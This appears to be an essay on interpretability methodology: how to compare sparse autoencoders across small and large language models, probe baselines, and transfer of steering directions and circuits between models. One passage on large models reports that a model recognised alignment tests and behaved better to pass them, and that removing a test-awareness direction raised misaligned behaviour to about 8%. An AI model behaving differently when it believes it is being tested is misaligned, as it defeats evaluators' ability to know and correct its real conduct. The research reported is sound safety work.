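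A better tool has a higher expected score on either model, so ranking tools on the same model is fair if the noise is small enough. Comparing scores across models isn't fair, because on sparse probing a tool with *q* = 0.6 would score 0.68 on the weak model, while a tool half as good would score 0.74 on the strong one.

Normalizing the scores can make α and λ equal, but it leaves more noise in the weak model's scores. It also can't help if the metric measures different things on the two models. For example, SCR tested the removal of gender on Pythia-70M and of profession on Gemma-2-2B. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prompt meant to measure one model's uncertainty might measure another's policy on refusing requests.

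*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites researchers who consider full invariance too restrictive for comparing cultures. Some questions about SAEs can also be answered without it. A researcher can find out whether Matryoshka SAEs are better than other designs on both models as long as scores rise with quality on each model and the noise is low enough to see the difference. Saying that the advantage is twice as large on one model requires λ to be equal, and comparing scores directly between models requires both λ and α to be equal.

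*Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares bias scores across languages, suggests two checks. The first is to run the same procedure twice in the same language and measure how much the scores differ. The second is to test whether the results for individual items carry over from one language to the other. A researcher comparing Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M could likewise retrain the SAEs on each model to measure the noise, then check whether the same concepts are easy and the same SAEs do well on both models. If the ranking of SAEs reverses even though the probes are equally accurate on both models, weak concepts are probably not the reason.

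A researcher can also check whether metrics that should measure the same thing agree with each other more than with unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated. Sparse probing and SCR on professions, for example, should rank SAEs in a similar order. If they agree on a large model but not on a small one, at least one of them probably doesn't measure SAE quality on the small model.

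### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to choose between SAEs A and B for a small model, using three concepts. Each test set has 1,000 texts, half of them with the label. Before looking at the SAEs' scores, the researcher decides to count a concept only if its probe beats both baselines by at least 0.05. All the numbers are invented:

| | Positive review | Nurse | Sarcastic review |
|---|---|---|---|
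| Full-activation probe | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Same probe, random weights | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Words only | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Outputs changed by a supervised edit | 41% | 4% | 2% |
| Outputs changed by a random edit | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| SAE A, one latent | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| SAE B, one latent | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

SAEs A and B have almost equal average scores, 0.693 and 0.687, so a researcher who skipped the checks would judge them equally good.

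The model clearly represents positive reviews. The probe beats the words-only classifier by 0.11, many times the sampling error of about 0.01, and the edit changes the output, so this concept can be used to compare the SAEs. A leads by 0.06, which is more than the roughly 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a sparse probing average. A single concept is noisier than an average, so the researcher repeats the evaluation with new samples of reviews, and A stays ahead.

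The probe for nurses has an accuracy of 0.86, but this is no better than the words-only classifier. To check whether the model also has a concept of nurses, the researcher collects 300 biographies with misleading words and tests both on them. The probe's accuracy falls to 0.58 and the classifier's to 0.57. The researcher concludes that the probe relies mostly on words. She therefore leaves nurses out of the ranking, since B's small lead on nurses may only mean that it has a better latent for a word like "nursing".

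The probe cannot read sarcasm from the small model. Bad labels could be the cause, so the researcher runs the same probe on the next larger model in the family. The probe scores 0.71 there, while the words-only classifier stays at 0.52. The labels are therefore usable, and the small model is probably too weak for this concept.

The researcher picks A for work on sentiment in this model, makes no claim about professions, and moves the work on sarcasm to the larger model.

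### A real case on Pythia-160M

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a new way of training SAEs on the same small model that caused the difficulty in SAEBench, and included probes on the original activations. Deshpande added a penalty to the usual reconstruction loss for changing what linear probes can read. For a batch of *n* activations *X*, the matrix

K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

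turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best linear probe for them, where λ limits the size of the probe's weights. The penalty compares these predictions with those of a probe fitted to the reconstruction, using random targets, so it needs no concept labels. On GPT-2 small, it reduced the disagreement by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of SAEs with almost equal reconstruction errors.

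Deshpande compared one new SAE with one ordinary SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 113 labeled tasks grouped into 60 families of concepts. With five latents per task, the new SAE's average AUROC was 0.0039 lower (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower). This loss is very small, and the new SAE did better on 29 of the 60 families.

The additional probes help to show whether the tool was at fault or Pythia-160M lacked the concepts. Deshpande fitted them to the original activations, to each SAE's full reconstruction and to its complete set of latents. If the concepts are readable from the original activations but not from five latents, the SAEs have failed to concentrate information that was available. The two SAEs were almost equal on the full reconstruction and the complete set of latents, so the new one hadn't simply lost the concepts.

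The probe results on the original activations appear as averages in a plot, so some of the 60 families could be unreadable. But unreadable families alone probably wouldn't hide a useful improvement. Suppose the new SAE gained 0.03 on 20 families that the model represents well and nothing on the other 40. The average would be 0.01 higher, well outside the interval. Unreadable concepts pull the average difference toward zero, but they don't turn a gain into a loss unless the new SAE does worse on them.

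This SAE therefore didn't concentrate the benchmark's concepts better than its partner. The study doesn't establish that Pythia-160M has learned those concepts, because it has no words-only or random-weights baseline for these tasks. The result also depends on a single pair of SAEs, each trained on 25 million tokens. The interval accounts for the choice of concept families but not for variation between training runs, so Deshpande doesn't claim that the new method is worse in general. It is still unknown whether the method would help on a more capable model.

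### Does leaving out concepts bias the result?

Leaving out concepts, as the worked example did with two of its three, can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a strong model passes the checks on 50 concepts and a weak one passes on only the 20 easiest. Each model's SAE averages 0.80 on those 20, and the strong model's SAE averages 0.70 on the other 30. The strong model's SAE then averages 0.74 overall, compared with 0.80 for the weak model's, so the weak model appears to have the better SAE.

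To compare two models, the researcher should use only the concepts that pass the capability check on both, and report how many failed on each. This makes the comparison fairer but narrower. The shared concepts will mostly be easy ones, so a design that helps only with difficult concepts would show no advantage.

Some concepts also pass the selection because their probes happened to score well on that test set, so the researcher should choose concepts on one set of texts and score the tools on another. The selection must not depend on the tools' own scores, since dropping concepts that every SAE does badly on would hide real failures. Deshpande's software guards against accidental omissions by stopping the whole run if any result is missing.

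Latents sometimes outperform the full-activation probe, so excluding a concept because that probe failed could remove a case in which the tool did especially well. Researchers can keep these cases visible by publishing the scores for excluded concepts in a separate table, which takes almost no extra work.

### Can a failed probe show that a concept is absent?

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because the model might encode it nonlinearly, at another layer, or at a token the probe doesn't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The probe may also have had too few labeled examples. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.2% with 240,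 but only to 63.6% with 320. If accuracy has leveled off like this, adding labels probably won't make a failed probe succeed.

More powerful probes can learn much of the task themselves, as the control tasks showed, so if only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the researcher should also train it on a control task. Reporting that a concept was "not linearly readable at layer 8 with 4,000 labels" is more accurate than calling it absent.

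To choose concepts for an evaluation, though, a researcher doesn't have to prove that the model lacks the ones left out. An SAE's encoder is a linear step followed by a simple threshold, so, like a linear probe, it would usually miss a concept that the model represents in a complicated nonlinear form. Low scores on that concept would do little to separate a good SAE from a bad one, whether the model lacks the concept or represents it in such a form. A claim about the model itself, such as that Pythia-160M has no concept of nurses, needs stronger evidence. Several kinds of probe would have to fail to find the concept at several layers, and the model's behavior would have to show no sign of it.

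## Which models should interpretability researchers study?

If a model fails these checks, a researcher can look for other concepts or study another model. Most published work uses small models, mid-sized open models (whose weights anyone can download), large recent models, or toy models for which researchers know the right answer. Each choice has a good argument for it.

### Small models

Small models take little enough compute that a researcher can study them thoroughly, training SAEs at many points in the model and repeating each training run several times. Repeated runs matter because the training seed can affect a score more than the SAE's design does, as Chanin found with Matryoshka SAEs. The Pythia models also come with saved training checkpoints, which Stecher and colleagues used to follow features from the first training step to the last.

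*Position* (2025) proposes requiring AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their largest models, on the grounds that findings from small models carry over to large ones. It argues that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and that capabilities rise smoothly with size. It also cites toy experiments in which small networks stored many features in superposition and larger ones gradually gave each feature its own direction.

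But a capability that rises smoothly can still be close to zero in a model with 160 million parameters. In the earlier SCR example, the weak model also needed about 15 times as many test biographies as the strong one to reach the same precision. Gemma-2-2B has about 16 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, so the extra texts would use up nearly all the compute saved by running the smaller model. The SAEs also shrink less than the models. With 65,000 latents, the encoder and decoder have about 300 million weights for Gemma-2-2B and 100 million for Pythia-160M.

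I think small models are still suitable for studying general questions about training, because researchers can choose concepts the model has. Even Pythia-70M has some readable professions, and someone who studies how features form during training may not care which features they are. But a small model doesn't help someone who needs a concept it lacks.

### Mid-sized open models

Karvonen and colleagues focused on Gemma-2-2B because its concepts are probably stronger than Pythia-160M's and because it "better represents real-world usage". A test by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, supports the idea that some concepts become usable at about this size. They looked for a "correctness direction" in 11 models trained to follow instructions. For each of 50 labeled questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the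 activations for the right one, then averaged the results. They used this direction to pick answers to 500 other questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy without the direction | Accuracy with the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 billion | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 45% | 49% |
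| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 52% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 52% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 billion | 53% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 billion | 64% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 58% | 82% |

The direction did little or nothing for the two smallest models. Above that size, parameter count is a poor guide to how well it works. Phi-3-mini beat a model twice its size, and Gemma-2-9B beat one almost eight times its size. A recent small model may be a better choice than an older, larger one, so researchers should measure competence on each task separately instead of relying on size. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the direction from Llama-3.2-1B reached 73%, slightly more than the 71% for Qwen2.5-7B.

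Mid-sized models are also affordable to study. Karvonen and colleagues timed their evaluations of SAEs with 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup, such as saving activations and training probes, is needed only once per model and layer.

| Evaluation | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, SCR and TPP | 11 | 42 |
| Feature absorption | 26 | 33 |
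| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| Reconstruction and automated interpretability | 18 | 0 |
| Total in the published table | 110 | 152 |

The set-up times add up to 153 because of rounding. The accompanying text gives totals of 65 minutes per SAE and 107 for set-up. Both are 45 minutes lower than the table's, which is RAVEL's time in each column, so the text probably leaves out RAVEL.

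Comparing two SAE designs at six sparsity levels would take 12 × 110 + 152 = 1,472 minutes, or about a day. With only sparse probing, SCR and TPP, it would take about three hours. These three metrics use saved activations, so studying a larger model mainly increases the set-up time, whereas RAVEL repeatedly runs the edited model.

Training the SAEs takes additional compute, but a first comparison may not need the full 500 million tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues tested checkpoints of two SAE designs, many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. They caution that small improvements in a score can still reflect important improvements in the SAE, especially with large dictionaries.

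The main drawback of studying Gemma-2-2B is that so many researchers use it that the field could end up with tools that suit one model's peculiarities. AxBench, Chanin's audit and the experiments with partly random SAEs all used it. Repeating the main comparison on a second model family would reduce this risk, and seems reasonable to ask because each comparison takes about a day. Gemma-2-2B is also too weak for some tests, as the unlearning evaluation showed. Researchers in that position need either a more capable model or an easier test.

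### Large recent models

Some behaviors only appear in capable models. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

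Nobody could have solved this problem by studying Pythia-160M, since a model has to recognize a test before it can behave differently in one. The 8% is a rough estimate of how the model would behave in real use, because the edit removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed its behavior in other ways.

However, large models are harder to study. Outside researchers can't read the activations of a closed model such as Claude. Reliable labels are also scarce, because capable models often recognize that the scenarios in deception tests are fictional. Building interpretability tools for large models can also require a lot of storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, a collection of tools for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

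These costs matter less for an audit than for a complete description of the model. Anthropic's researchers needed only one direction rather than a full dictionary. Discussing the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The lack of reliable labels is harder to work around, and it can be worse in a larger model.

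### Toy and synthetic models

With artificial data, a researcher can compare a tool's output with the truth. Chanin could test SCR on a perfect dictionary only because he had created all the features himself. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. Toy models can also help explain a problem found in a real model, as they did with feature absorption.

Toy models may differ from real ones in ways that matter. Karvonen and colleagues note that the metrics for chess and Othello models can't be applied to language models. Wu and colleagues created AxBench partly because earlier steering benchmarks had compared only a few methods, at toy scales. Chanin's SCR results changed when he varied how often the artificial features were active, and it's unclear which setting is closest to Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B.

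I think toy models are still useful because they can help researchers catch bad metrics. If a metric ranks a perfect dictionary badly under controlled conditions, researchers would need a strong reason to trust it on real activations. If the metric passes, they still need to test it on a real model.

Researchers can also combine real models with artificial text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a custom grammar to generate English sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). It evaluates SAEs on these sentences for both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so it is also a good test of whether findings carry over between model sizes.

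### Do findings from a small model hold for a larger one?

Mueller and colleagues chose simple concepts and confirmed that linear probes could read them, so the usual problem with weak models was unlikely to arise. For each concept, they found the latent that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how much each concept had changed. They defined selectivity as

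selectivity = |change in the target concept| / Σ |change in each unrelated concept|

A selectivity of 0.25 means the combined side effects were four times as large as the intended effect. The researchers also made two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the SAEs' training sentences to see whether the SAEs would confuse them. The table gives the average selectivity at a low and a high correlation between the concepts. SSAEs are SAEs trained on the differences between pairs of inputs.

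| SAE design | Correlation between concepts | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The main findings were the same in both models. All the averages are below 1, so steering usually changed unrelated concepts more, in total, than the intended one. SAEs split concepts over many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so interactions between latents can't explain the side effects.

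The results for the two models differ in their details. As the correlation between concepts increased, the selectivity of TopK SAEs fell on Pythia-70M but rose on Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who used only the smaller model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one. SSAEs were better than publicly available SAEs at identifying concepts in Pythia-70M, but not in Gemma-2-2B. Model size may not explain this second difference, because the public SAEs for the two models had different designs. Mueller and colleagues reported the steering scores without error bars, so some of the differences could be noise.

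Even so, the general weaknesses of SAEs carried over, while comparisons between SAE designs were less reliable. This resembles SAEBench, where reconstruction trends were the same on both models but the Matryoshka advantage on SCR differed. In this case, though, probes could detect the concepts, so weak concepts are probably not the only reason comparisons change between models.

### Can a tool move from one model to another?

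Researchers can also test transfer directly by building a tool on one model and using it on another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) did this within model families by fitting a linear map, plus a constant, from a small model's activations to a larger model's. Steering directions from the small model, once mapped, worked on the larger one.

Armstrong and colleagues extended this approach to 110 pairs of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran the same unlabeled prompts through both models, fitted a linear map between their activations, and used it to translate a direction from one to the other. They compared its effect with that of a direction built on the target model itself:

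recovery = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E_0 is the result with no direction. For a direction that makes a model refuse requests, recovery was 54% with a map fitted on ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. The difference in model size hardly affected recovery. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the native effect on Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

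The choice of prompts used to fit the map mattered much more. Recovery was 2% with a map fitted only on grade-school math problems. A direction may therefore fail to transfer because the map is poor, even if the larger model represents the concept in a corresponding way.

But Armstrong and colleagues averaged recovery only over target models on which the native tool worked. For ARC-Challenge, this excluded Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their results are strong evidence that when two models both represent a concept, a simple map can often connect their representations, but they don't show that a finding will transfer if one of the models lacks the concept. The method saves labels, but it requires running both models, so researchers still need access to the larger one.

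Transferring a circuit is harder than transferring a direction. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behavior, including attention heads, which move information between token positions. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) scored the importance of each component in a small model and learned a map that predicts which components matter in a larger one. To test a predicted circuit, they kept its components intact and replaced the activations of all the others with activations from a corrupted prompt. The score measures how much of the model's performance survives, summarized over circuits of different sizes.

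These are their results for multiple-choice questions. The last column, which I added, subtracts the score of a random map from both the transferred and the direct score before dividing:

| Small → large model | Random map | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
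| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

On Qwen-2.5, the transferred circuits were barely better than random. On Llama-3, recovery fell by half when the target grew from 3 to 8 billion parameters, because the direct method did much better on the larger model. Shao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that larger gaps make transfer harder, but the transferred circuit's own score hardly changed (0.48 and 0.51). The test set also had only 50 questions, and the table uses the best of up to three ways of training the map, so small differences mean little.

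Shao and colleagues review more encouraging earlier work on mechanisms in general, in which Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms at different model sizes and training checkpoints, although the specific components varied. Studying a small model may therefore help researchers understand the algorithm a larger model uses, but is less likely to help them find the components that implement it.

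How well findings transfer between models may also depend on which part of the computation a researcher studies. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the activations of different models with CKA, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.875 before the layers where the models settle on an answer and 0.274 after them, so findings about how models process their input should transfer better than findings about late-stage reasoning. But similar activations may play different roles, and according to the paper, some features that models share don't affect their output.

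### Architecture as well as size

Two models of the same size can differ in their attention design. In multi-head attention, the older design, each head computes its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to select and pass on information. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied three types of circuit in six models and found that attention design predicted a circuit's structure better than parameter count did. With grouped-query attention, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and stopped working when those heads were removed, whereas with multi-head attention they were spread out and varied with the input.

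*Convergence Without Understanding* also found a difference between the designs, but it seems to be in the opposite direction. Intervening on the most influential single head changed up to 43 to 63% of answers in models with multi-head attention, compared with 20% in models with grouped-query attention. Both results could be right, since the two papers used different tasks, but it is too early to call either design easier to interpret.

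SAEBench's two main models also differ in attention type, with Pythia-160M using multi-head attention and Gemma-2-2B using grouped-query attention. It's unclear whether this affects SAEs on the residual stream. Because of this difference, many classic findings from older small models may also need checking on newer ones.

To predict results for a large model, a researcher should therefore test several sizes of the same architecture and check the trend on a held-out larger model. Madsen and colleagues did this with their models trained on labeled concepts. They predicted the 8-billion-parameter model's validation loss to within 0.11 nats, but some of their predictions for interpretability metrics were less accurate, so a smooth trend in general performance doesn't guarantee one in every interpretability metric.

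### What do research groups recommend?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends choosing a task before choosing a method. The team uses a *proxy task*, an objective test that stands in for a real goal such as making advanced AI safe. Success on the task should convince a researcher that they have made progress toward that goal. By this standard, a model that can't do the task is a poor choice, however convenient it is. The team also recommends starting in a "robustly useful setting", limiting the time spent on open-ended exploration, and trying simple methods such as prompting and probing before inventing new ones.

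This advice partly comes from disappointment with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, now regrets measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity instead of proxy tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers using a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Researchers who fall back on reconstruction metrics because the model they study is weak could end up with the same regret.

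One commenter objected that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would be used. This argument could justify studying a small model just because researchers have a better chance of understanding it completely. The DeepMind team accepts curiosity-driven projects, but wants researchers to validate what they find on a proxy task.

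Google DeepMind's team has put less emphasis on basic SAE research but still publishes SAEs for others to use. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team moved from Gemma 2 to the more advanced Gemma 3 family so that researchers could study more complex behavior. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. They also trained transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and tools that span several layers.

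Each size has SAEs for both the pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions, according to Google's model card *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*. This avoids the mismatch between SAEs and model version in AxBench. To study the question SAEBench raised, a researcher could measure how concept-level scores change across five models of one family without training any SAEs, although comparing SAE designs would still require training more.

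By late 2026, open models with published SAEs also included GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Available SAEs influence which models researchers study. Mueller and colleagues, for example, chose Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B because both already had public SAEs. Using existing SAEs saves a lot of work, but researchers still have to check that the model has the concepts being studied.

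The best choice depends on the research question:

| Research question | Suitable models | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool is better? | A mid-sized open model such as Gemma-2-2B, then one from another family | Use only concepts that pass the capability checks, and train each tool from several seeds |
| How do concepts form? | A suite with training checkpoints, such as Pythia | Choose concepts that the finished model represents, and don't rely on an SAE fitted only to the final checkpoint |
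| Why does a model show a certain behavior? | The model itself or, if it is closed, the smallest open model that shows the same behavior | Check by hand that the behavior is the same, and confirm findings on the original model where possible |
| Does a metric measure what it should? | Artificial activations with known features, then trained and random-weights versions of a real model | Treat success on artificial data as a first step only |
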